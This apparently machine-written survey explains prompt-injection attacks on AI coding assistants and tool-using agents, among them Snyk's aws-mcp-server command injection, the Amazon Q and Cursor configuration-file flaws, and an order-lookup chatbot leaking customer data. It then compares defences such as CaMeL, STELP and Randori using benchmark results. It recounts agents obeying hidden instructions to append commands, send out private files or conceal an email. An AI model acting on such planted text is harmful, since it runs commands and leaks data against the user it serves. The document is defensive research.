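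The aws-mcp-server project, which is community-made and not Amazon's own, lets an AI assistant manage Amazon's cloud platform, AWS, by running the AWS command-line program. Snyk's *Prompt Injection Meets MCP* (2025) describes how text in a code repository could change the commands the server ran.

A developer downloads a repository with a file that contains an encoded instruction disguised as a comment. They open the project in Cursor, a code editor with an AI assistant, and refer the assistant to that file. Later they ask it to list their cloud storage. The model produces the right command but, as the comment instructed, adds a second command at the end. When Cursor asks for approval of the call, the developer sees a familiar command and agrees. The server checks the command and passes it to the operating system, which runs both parts with the server's privileges.

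Both checks were incomplete. The developer could see the tool call, but an approval prompt works only if the user reads to the end. The server checked that the command started with `aws` and did not directly call certain critical services, which does not rule out a second command after the first. Snyk suggests that developers of such servers may feel safe because the server usually runs locally and accepts no connections from the internet. However, an attacker who could not connect to the server could still reach it by writing text that the model would process.

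The attack worked only if the developer explicitly referred to the poisoned file. Downloading the repository or asking vague questions about it was not enough. Snyk's demonstration only printed the current user's name, but a different command could have stolen keys or files.

Snyk reported the flaw, CVE-2025-5277, on April 8, 2025. The maintainer partly fixed it two days later and finished the fix after Snyk pointed out the remaining vulnerable code. GCVE (2025) lists versions before 1.3.0 as affected. The code excerpt in Snyk's report splits the command into arguments and runs it without a shell, the program that interprets command separators. That would prevent the attack described above, so the excerpt probably shows a partly fixed version. Running commands this way is the closest equivalent to a parameterized query, because text in an argument can't start another command.

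After the repair, researchers at Trend Micro's Trend Research reported another way past the list of allowed commands in September 2025. According to Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) aws-mcp-server Command Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), the maintainer rejected the report in December, and the organization published the flaw in March 2026 without a fix. A companion flaw had the same cause. ZeroPath's *Brief Summary* (2026), an analysis by a security vendor, says that researchers confirmed it in version 1.3.0, which was supposed to be safe from the first flaw. An attacker who could reach the server over a network could exploit these flaws directly, without a model or a login.

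The project has since stopped filtering commands. AWS MCP Server's *Security Architecture* explains that attackers can get around pattern matching, that piped commands (which pass one program's output to another) bypassed the filter anyway, and that permissions belong in AWS. The server now relies on AWS's own access policies and process isolation. PyPI's *AWS MCP Server*, the package's download page, tells users that the access policy is their security boundary and that the server runs whatever AWS commands the model requests.

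Enforcing authorization through the AWS policy is sensible, because if the policy allows only reading, AWS will refuse to create a user, whatever the model has read. But the policy applies to the developer's credentials, so if the developer's account can delete a storage area, an injected instruction could still cause its deletion. The credentials can also leak from the sandbox, because the server needs them and the sandbox allows network access. ZeroPath points out that mounting them as read-only does not stop an injected command from reading and sending them.

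The security document also assumes that the person using the assistant is the trusted person who configured the server. The developer in Snyk's attack met that assumption, but a stranger had written some of the text that determined the command.

### A file reader and a web reader

Snyk's other case needed two tools. Its researchers connected an agent running GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, to a server that fetches web pages and to markdownify-mcp, which converts files and pages to Markdown. When the user asked the agent to fetch a page, the agent followed hidden instructions on the page to convert a private file and then fetch an address containing the file's contents.

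The file tool did not check which files it was allowed to read, an ordinary bug recorded as CVE-2025-5273. The web tool worked as intended. Snyk supplied fixes for markdownify-mcp, and its maintainer accepted them the day after the report. Restricting the readable files removes the private data from this attack, but the agent can still read a stranger's page and send out any data its other tools provide. Installing a third tool, such as a mail reader, could recreate the problem even if that tool has no bugs.

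### Configuration files that run programs

Many programming tools read configuration files that can contain commands, such as those to set up or build a project. The Next Web's *A single config file in a cloned repository could steal your AWS credentials* reports a flaw involving such files in Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant. Amazon patched the flaw in 2026.

According to Hyrax (2026), a vendor's blog, the attack began when a developer opened a downloaded repository and activated Amazon Q, an extension to a code editor. The extension read a project file that listed MCP servers and ran the commands in that file to start them. The resulting programs inherited the developer's environment, including any active AWS credentials. Wiz, the security company that investigated the flaw, found "no prompt, no consent, no workspace trust check." It built a malicious repository and used it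 to run an AWS command with the developer's credentials.

Amazon Q's developers had added a feature for connecting tools, and the extension treated a stranger's file as though the user had written it. The attack did not go through the model, so a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have stopped it. Amazon's fix, in version 1.65.0 of its language server (a background program that supports the editor), enforces a trust boundary before such a file can take effect. The Next Web reports that Amazon also updated the plugins for four editors.

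Abu (2025), another report from Aim Labs, describes an attack on Cursor (CVE-2025-54135). The assistant used an MCP server to fetch outside data, and instructions in that data led it to rewrite Cursor's list of MCP servers. Cursor then ran the attacker's commands. Its developers fixed this in version 1.3. The attack closely resembles the one on Windsurf, but the malicious text came through an MCP server instead of a web page.

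Asking the user to approve an edit may not prevent an attack. *Cuckoo Attack* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies requests in which the user wants the assistant to change a configuration file. The assistant looks up guidance online, follows an attacker's version of it, and adds a harmful command. The edit looks normal because it is part of the requested task. The command runs later, each time the developer builds the project. The researchers inserted a harmful command in all nine combinations of assistant and editor that they tested. Their prototype could run arbitrary commands in every assistant except Cursor.

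More than half of the surveyed developers delegated this kind of configuration to an assistant. People rarely recheck a configuration file once it works. The feature existed before the assistant, but an attacker then had to get the developer to copy the malicious line, whereas now the assistant may copy it instead.

This could also limit Amazon's fix. If an editor prompts the developer only once to trust a project, that approval also covers commands an assistant adds later. A stricter check would prompt again whenever the commands change and show the developer what will run.

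### A real order-lookup chatbot

Business chatbots can fail the way the hypothetical shop's did. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian summarize a publicly documented case in which a chatbot open to the public took an order number from the user's message and passed it to a lookup function. The function fetched the order without checking who was asking or whether the order was theirs.

The tester asked for the "digital address" on an order and received an email address. Further questions produced street names, cities and the shipping details of several orders at once. The paper labels the request a prompt injection, but the request, like the one for order 10483, contains no attack text.

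Order numbers had a fixed prefix followed by six digits, so there were a million possible combinations, and the chatbot did not limit how many requests a person could make. At one order per second, someone could try them all in less than twelve days. At ten orders per message and one message per second, it would take a little over a day.

According to the paper, the replies contained other customers' details, so the test disclosed personal data. Rehberger, by contrast, could demonstrate the DeepSeek flaw on his own account. The fix is the same ownership check that the shop needed.

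The security company Quarkslab describes a red-team exercise, or simulated attack, in which its testers started with a low-privileged account and took over an administrator's by combining flaws in a model's integration with ordinary web flaws. Quarkslab identifies trust in the model as the first failure in the chain.

Some developers already separate models with different privileges. The security company Tenable reported in November 2025 that ChatGPT delegated browsing to a second model, SearchGPT, which had no access to the user's memories or conversation. A malicious page could influence SearchGPT but, in theory, could not make it reveal that data. The first model must still treat SearchGPT's answer as untrusted, because the answer may repeat instructions from the page.

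### Why disclosed cases are a biased sample

A disclosed attack shows that an attack path existed in a particular version of a product, but not how often attackers used it or how many similar products have one. Researchers tend to pick well-known products with valuable data, and they rarely publish failed attempts. Nobody knows how many products they have examined, so the number of disclosed flaws can't be turned into a rate. Twenty flaws would mean a rate of 10% if researchers had examined 200 products, and 80% if they had examined 25.

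Vendors also influence which cases become public. Microsoft's security team received the EchoLeak report five months before the public could read it. A company that fixes a hosted service may have little need to tell its customers, although a flaw in published code is harder to fix without anyone noticing.

"No known exploitation" is stronger evidence from a vendor that has searched its logs than from a public database, because attackers don't publish their work and the known attacks were designed to leave few traces. EchoLeak's email included an instruction to Copilot not to mention the email. ShadowLeak sent data out from the provider's servers, so the provider would have the best chance of noticing.

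The database labels can be weaker evidence than they look. The EchoLeak record and the aws-mcp-server record (OpenCVE, *CVE-2025-5277*, 2025) both have the exploitation status "none". Each status first appeared within an hour of the entry's description. It may well have been accurate that day, but it is a poor guide to what attackers did in the following months, when the method was public and some users of aws-mcp-server had presumably not updated.

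The choice of targets probably makes the average product look more vulnerable than it is, while secrecy makes real attacks look rarer than they are. These biases don't necessarily cancel out, because the first distorts the count of flaws and the second the count of victims.

### How the repairs compare

Some fixes closed the path that a researcher had demonstrated, while others added a check at a trust boundary, which also covers undiscovered attacks.

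| Product | Repair | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Strip certain links and images from outside content | Closes a path | Other ways to send data out |
| Copilot | Restrict the use of outside communications | Adds a boundary check | Outsiders' text that an employee has copied into an internal file |
| aws-mcp-server (2025) | Correct the handling of commands | Closes a path | Other ways around the command filter |
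| aws-mcp-server (current) | Replace the filter with AWS permissions and isolation | Moves the check to another boundary | Harmful actions that the user's account may perform |
| Amazon Q | Enforce trust before a project's file can start programs | Adds a boundary check | Possibly, later changes to a trusted project |

The best evidence that closing an attack path is not always enough comes from aws-mcp-server, where researchers bypassed the same filter again in the version with the first fix. The evidence from Copilot is weaker because it is unclear from the later advisories whether the flaws were related.

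Boundary checks take away more functionality than closing a path does. Restricting outside mail makes Copilot less useful, and a read-only AWS account can't do much of the work people install the server for. Closing a path usually takes nothing away from the user, so it is the natural first response to a report with a deadline. Microsoft could also do it for every customer at once, whereas the maintainer of a downloadable package can only release a new version, which each user then has to install.

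Security checks need to cover whether the user wanted the specific action. AWS can check whether an account may delete a storage area, and Amazon Q can ask whether a developer trusts a project, but neither check establishes whether the developer wanted a particular deletion. In Snyk's attack, Cursor did ask the developer to approve the specific command, but the command was long and its harmful part came last.

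## Tests of defences placed between the layers

Disclosed attacks show where a check was missing or weak, but not how well a sound check works or how much it interferes with ordinary use. Testing that requires counting both the attacks a defence stops and the legitimate tasks it blocks. Researchers have done this mostly for elaborate designs, and much less for the simple checks that security guides recommend first.

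### Encoding and schemas

Output encoding makes special characters in a model's reply harmless before another program displays or interprets it. Which characters are special depends on that program. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an application that passed a model's reply to a template engine, which builds pages and evaluates anything between double curly braces. Encoding for a web page doesn't change curly braces, so the same reply could be harmless in the browser and still run code on the server. The developer should give the engine a fixed template and pass in the reply as a value, much as a parameterized query keeps input separate from the database command.

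A strict schema limits what the model can pass to its tools. The shop's schema accepts only a five-digit order number, so a database command attached to the number never reaches the plugin. The developer has to write one definition per tool and give up tools whose arguments are too varied to describe narrowly.

OWASP recommends both checks but doesn't measure how well either works. The lack of measurement matters less for encoding than for a filter, because a browser will not run correctly encoded text, whatever the model wrote. But developers may not apply the encoding everywhere they use a model's output.

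### Checking the user's permission

An authorization check guards the boundary between a tool call and the data behind it. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a formal definition of the failure it prevents. If *R* is the set of permitted pairs of requester and resource, a confused deputy attack occurs when

(user, resource) ∉ *R* but (agent, resource) ∈ *R*.

In the paper's example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks for everyone's salary, and an agent that has access for administrative work runs the query. In the shop, *R* contains (plugin's account, order 10483) but not (customer, order 10483). A plugin that looks up the customer's pair refuses the request, whatever led the model to make it.

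This definition is narrower than the usual one. It excludes PortSwigger's email assistant, whose user was entitled to forward their own mail.

Developers often have to add the check themselves. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks and found that they provide capability gates, which determine the tools an agent may use, but do not authorize individual calls by default. A gate could give the shop's chatbot `get_order` and withhold a tool for deleting orders, but it would not limit which orders the chatbot can look up.

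*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a broker, a program between agents and their tools that limits each agent to the authority it was given. In test attacks, the broker confined a hijacked agent to its delegated task and added only microseconds of delay. A hijacked agent could still do harm if its task is as broad as managing someone's email.

### Least privilege and outgoing requests

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies least privilege at five levels: which tools the model can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, what the arguments contain, how much data the tool returns, and how much authority a second agent receives. The shop could limit the returned data by leaving out the street address when a customer asks only about an order's status.

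Finding the smallest sufficient set of permissions is harder than the principle of least privilege suggests, because two sets can each be enough for a task although neither contains the other. For example, one might allow an agent to read every folder, and the other to read and edit a single folder. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish, and found no single smallest set for 3.2% of the Google tasks and about 30% to 33% of the tasks on Microsoft Graph, the company's interface to services such as email and files. In these cases the developer has to decide which risk is worse. Microsoft's risk scale offers limited help, because it gives the same level to one set that reaches 355 functions and another that reaches 11.

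An agent could also receive separate permissions for each request. *Authorization Architectures* describes PAuth, a system that derives these permissions from the user's wording. It warns that the wording can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user intended.

Limits on outgoing requests guard the boundary between the application and other machines. OWASP recommends a content security policy, which tells the browser where a page may load scripts and images from. EchoLeak showed that one weak service among the allowed sources can let an attacker bypass the policy.

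A server-side check can stop a tool from fetching internal addresses. This would have stopped all five attacks on TicketOracle with any of the seven models. A concert assistant has no reason to fetch its own site's administrative pages. An assistant such as Deep Research has to visit unfamiliar pages, so restricting it to a short list of permitted sites would defeat its purpose.

### Restricting generated code with STELP

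Some applications have to run code that a model wrote, as Vanna did to draw charts. Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *STELP*, present a system for doing this more safely. Its Python version works in four steps:

1. A parser turns the program into a tree of its parts, such as assignments, loops and function calls.
2. STELP compares the tree with the language features that the developer permits, and rejects anything else.
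3. It runs the program one statement at a time, allowing only listed functions and packages and enforcing time limits. Calls to outside tools go through a separate proxy.
4. If STELP blocks the program, a second model explains the problem to the model that wrote it, which then tries again.

To test STELP, the researchers took 164 harmless programs from a public benchmark and had a model insert 12 types of flaws. After people removed the incorrect samples, 470 unsafe programs remained. STELP blocked all of them and ran 98.1% of the harmless ones. CodeShield, a tool from Meta that searches code for dangerous patterns, blocked 68% of the unsafe programs and allowed 93% of the harmless ones.

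The test favored STELP. The researchers wrote its list of permissions by hand and included only what the 164 harmless programs needed, so STELP was almost certain to allow a high proportion of them. Most of the unsafe programs failed because they called a function or package outside that list. A real application would also receive legitimate programs that the researchers had not seen when they wrote the list, and STELP would reject some of them.

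Not all the unsafe programs were attacks. In 34 of them, the flaw was writing past the end of an array, which ordinary Python already stops with an error. The model that inserted the flaws was not trying to get past STELP, so the perfect score is weak evidence that STELP would stop an attacker who knows which functions the list permits.

STELP added little delay. Across 262 programs, the median increase was 0.19 milliseconds and the mean was 4.93. The slowest program took 520 milliseconds longer, which would account for about 40% of the total increase. Blocked programs take longer because they need further model calls. A model repaired 90.2% of the samples in fewer than two retries, but about 8% took more than ten.

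STELP could have stopped JFrog's demonstration on Vanna if the list of functions allowed in chart code had left out those that read folders. STELP would not stop a program that calls a permitted tool with someone else's order number, so the tool still needs its own authorization check.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, guards several boundaries. It divides the work between a privileged model, which plans and never reads untrusted data, and a quarantined model, which reads that data but cannot call tools.

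Suppose the shop gives its chatbot a tool for sending email, and lets couriers add to the delivery notes. A customer asks the chatbot to email the delivery time of order 10482 to their friend Sam, and gives Sam's address. In simplified form, the privileged model writes this program:

```
order = get_order(10482)
time = ask_quarantined("When will this arrive?", order.note)
send_email("sam@example.com", time)
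```

The privileged model writes the program before any tool runs, so the delivery note cannot add or reorder steps. When the program runs, the quarantined model reads the note and returns a value for `time`. If the note contains an instruction, the quarantined model may follow it, but this can only affect that value.

A special interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its sources. It labels `time` as coming from the note and Sam's address as coming from the customer. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the security policies are Python functions. Before a tool runs, the policy checks the call and its arguments, then allows or denies the call and gives a reason. The shop's policy might require the recipient's address to come from the customer, in which case this email would be allowed.

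If the customer asked the chatbot to reply to the address in the note, the policy would block the reply, even when the courier is honest and the address is correct.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Researchers usually test such designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark that pairs ordinary user requests with instructions planted in the data an agent reads. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL's performance penalty on AgentDojo as comparatively modest. Two other teams ran CaMeL themselves and found a much larger penalty.

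Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, tested it on the benchmark's 16 banking tasks and repeated each task three times. They compared it with their own agent, Randori, which also tracks labels but lets the privileged model "endorse" an untrusted value, or mark it as acceptable for a particular use. The table totals the results across all models tested and counts only completed runs.

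| System | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---:|---:|
| CaMeL without policy checks | 66 of 96 (69%) | 5 of 622 |
| CaMeL with policy checks | 36 of 96 (38%) | 0 of 588 |
| Randori | 103 of 144 (72%) | 2 of 1,296 |
| Randori without endorsement | 56 of 96 (58%) | 0 of 864 |

The percentages are rough because there were only 16 different tasks, and the systems did not all run on the same models. The comparison between CaMeL with and without policy checks is more reliable because both versions ran on the same two models, GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5. The checks nearly halved the number of completed tasks on each model.

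In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL on five models and three groups of tasks. The results for three of the models show how much CaMeL's drawbacks depended on the task.

| Tasks completed without and with CaMeL | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Banking (16) | 7 → 6 | 15 → 6 | 9 → 7 |
| Slack messages (21) | 17 → 5 | 20 → 4 | 20 → 5 |
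| Travel (20) | 12 → 5 | 16 → 12 | 11 → 11 |
| Total (57) | 36 → 16 | 51 → 22 | 40 → 23 |

A policy that keeps untrusted text away from sensitive tools did not reduce the number of travel tasks Claude Haiku 4.5 completed, but it cut the number of Slack tasks completed by three quarters. Many of the Slack tasks, such as inviting someone whose email address is on their website, depend on outside text, so the policy blocks them even when that text is harmless.

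The banking results suggest that stronger models will not complete more of those tasks under CaMeL, although *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that the loss in completed tasks will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Across both studies, CaMeL with its checks on completed six or seven of the 16 banking tasks with each of seven models, from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.2. The rules seem to have set the limit, because otherwise the stronger models would have completed more. On the travel tasks, the five models completed between two and 14 of 20, so better models may well reduce the loss there.

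CaMeL remained effective against adaptive attacks. In AutoDojo, a model rewrites the planted text up to six times, and its only feedback is whether each version succeeded. The highest success rate against CaMeL was 1.8% (seven of 389 attacks), and all successes were in the travel tasks. PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions, blocked every standard attack on GPT-4o mini but let through 28% of the rewritten ones.

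An agent that completes fewer tasks gives an attacker fewer opportunities, so part of CaMeL's low attack success rate could come from its refusals. Refusals can't explain all of it, because CaMeL stopped every attack on the banking tasks while still completing six or seven of those tasks.

### Gaps in the tracking, and later designs

CaMeL's protection depends on accurate labels, and Garby and colleagues found three ways to lose them. The simplest was to insert an untrusted value into a longer text, which caused the value to be labelled as trusted. For example, a program that put `time` into the sentence "Your order arrives at …" would remove its untrusted label.

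The second gap involves steps that do not run. Suppose a program starts with two flags, both true. It sets the first to false if the customer's bank balance is above a certain amount, then sets the second to false if the first is still true. Finally, it sends an email if the second flag is true. When the balance is high, the step that would change the second flag never runs, so CaMeL leaves that flag labelled as public, and the email reveals that the balance is above that amount.

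The third gap is in the loop that retries failed programs, which runs outside the interpreter that tracks labels. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest. The last two gaps need a program of a particular form, which an attacker whose text reaches only the quarantined model cannot write. These gaps would therefore matter mainly if the attacker could influence the request or the privileged model wrote such code by accident.

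Randori runs its whole loop inside an interpreter with machine-checked proofs that rule out this class of flaw. It first tests each program on artificial data, so error messages from real data cannot influence the next version. The proofs assume that the developer has labelled the sources correctly and put checks on the sensitive tools.

*CaMeLoT* instead criticises CaMeL's policies for being "temporally local". Each policy examines one tool call, which makes it awkward to write a rule about a sequence, such as allowing a refund only after the warehouse has recorded the return. CaMeLoT adds temporal logic, a formal language for such rules, and checks the rules before the program runs.

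Other papers extend CaMeL to new settings. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* covers systems in which several agents pass data to one another. In such a system, an instruction stored in a database could reach the agent that queries the database and then the agent that coordinates the work. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a screen. The privileged model writes one plan with branches for what the screen might show, and a separate check for signs of an attack runs before each click.

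Security policies still block some tasks in systems written in stricter programming languages. Garby and colleagues report that TypeGuard, a later system written in Haskell, completed 15 of the 21 Slack tasks without its policies and eight with them. CaMeL completed seven under the same conditions. TypeGuard's developers observed that many tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit" and suggested asking the user to confirm those flows.

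### An allowed email with a false message

In the shop, each attack calls for a different check.

| Attack on the chatbot | Check that stops it |
|---|---|
| An order number with a database command attached | The schema or a parameterized query |
| A request for order 10483 | A comparison with the customer's ID from the session |
| A script in the model's reply | Output encoding on the chat page |
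| An image address that contains the customer's street address | A list of permitted image sources, unless a listed site forwards the request |
| A delivery note that tells the model to email the order to a stranger | A policy that the recipient's address must come from the customer |
| A delivery note that puts a false fee into the email to Sam | None of these |

In the last case, a dishonest courier writes that Sam must pay a customs fee on a certain website before the parcel can arrive. The customer asked for the email, Sam is the right recipient, and the program may use the tool. The quarantined model could even summarize the note accurately. Because the lie is in the content, nothing in the tool call distinguishes this email from an honest one.

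Both successful attacks on Randori were of this type. The task was to read a text file and pay as it instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. According to Garby and colleagues, the CaMeL paper also recorded two successful injections. One was the same payment case, which CaMeL's developers say it is not meant to stop. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's text matching counted this as an attack. Garby and colleagues found the same kinds of remaining case in four independent systems and call this the semantic limit of defences that track where data came from.

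The shop could narrow the gap by letting the quarantined model return only a date and a time, as in Brauchler's datatype gating. This would block the false fee but not a false time. The shop could also ask the customer to approve the email. Brauchler warns that the approval screen has to match the action, giving the example of a user who approves a friend request while the model calls a function that transfers money. The application should therefore show the actual recipient and text instead of the model's description of them. Even then, the customer may be unable to tell that the fee is false.

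### Testing the advice to distrust model output

Security guides often condense these checks into the rule that developers should treat model output as untrusted. OWASP tells developers to treat the model like any other user. Brauchler turns the rule into an exercise he calls "models as threat actors", in which developers imagine an attacker in place of each model and work out what the attacker could do. An attacker in place of the shop's model could request any order, write any markup and put any statement into an email. The exercise leads directly to the ownership check and the output encoding. It also exposes the problem with the email but doesn't solve that problem.

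The rule works best when the application can compare the output with information it has independently, such as the customer's ID. The TicketOracle experiments also support the rule, because a check in the tool would have worked equally well whichever model the site used.

Developers can also apply the rule too strictly. An application that never lets an untrusted value determine a sensitive action cannot pay a bill from a file. Randori without endorsement is almost this strict. On the two models that Garby and colleagues tested with and without endorsement, removing it reduced completed tasks from 67 to 56 of 96, and no attack succeeded in either version. Removing endorsement did block the one payment attack that had worked on another model, GPT-5.2.

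The rule also covers only downward trust. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian constructed a case in which an attacker's web page makes the victim's browser send a forged request that writes to an assistant's memory. The model produces no output at that point, but it later reads the false memory and may act on it. Preventing this requires checking who may write to the memory.

### The cost of checking at every boundary

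Hashemi Natanzi and Tang argue that defences at single points rarely combine into a secure system. A developer could object that checks at every boundary duplicate each other and make the product less useful, but the measurements support this objection for only some checks.

Checks in ordinary code, such as the broker, STELP and Pedro and colleagues' query rewriting, usually added very little delay. The checks in the shop's table block different attacks. The schema accepts order 10483 and the ownership check does not detect scripts in the reply, so removing either check would reopen an attack. When two checks cover the same attack, the second still helps if it catches some of what the first misses, as in the earlier calculation with three layers.

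The loss of usefulness is better documented, and it is large for defences that restrict what outside text may influence. In AutoDojo, PIGuard and another filter, ProtectAI, reduced the number of completed tasks by a quarter to a half on every model, because they also removed harmless text that the agent needed. The filters gave the least protection when users relied most on outside text for instructions. With PIGuard on GPT-4o mini, rewritten attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user had specified the whole task, and in 54.2% when the user had told the agent to do whatever a document said, though the second figure comes from only 24 cases.

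Progent and ROPE did better. Progent limits an agent's tool calls to a policy derived from the user's request, and ROPE tracks where sensitive arguments came from. The loss with each was at most seven percentage points on the three models in the main comparison, but on DeepSeek V4 Flash it was about 11 points for Progent and 16 for ROPE.

Not all of these results held on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. With GPT-4o mini, an undefended agent completed 46.7% of those tasks, compared with 43.3% under ROPE and 6.7% under Progent. ROPE's good result needs independent confirmation, because Ma and some of the same colleagues also developed it.

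The CaMeL results are the best test of whether a second check is redundant. Separating the plan from the data stopped all but five of 622 attacks by itself, and adding the policy checks then reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half. In about two thirds of the task and attack combinations, the attack needed a tool or file that the user's task would never involve, so few attacks remained for the policies to stop.

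However, two of the five successes were in that supposedly easy group. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool and used the file's contents to select the branch, which gave the attacker control of the plan again. With the policy checks on, none of the completed attacks succeeded.
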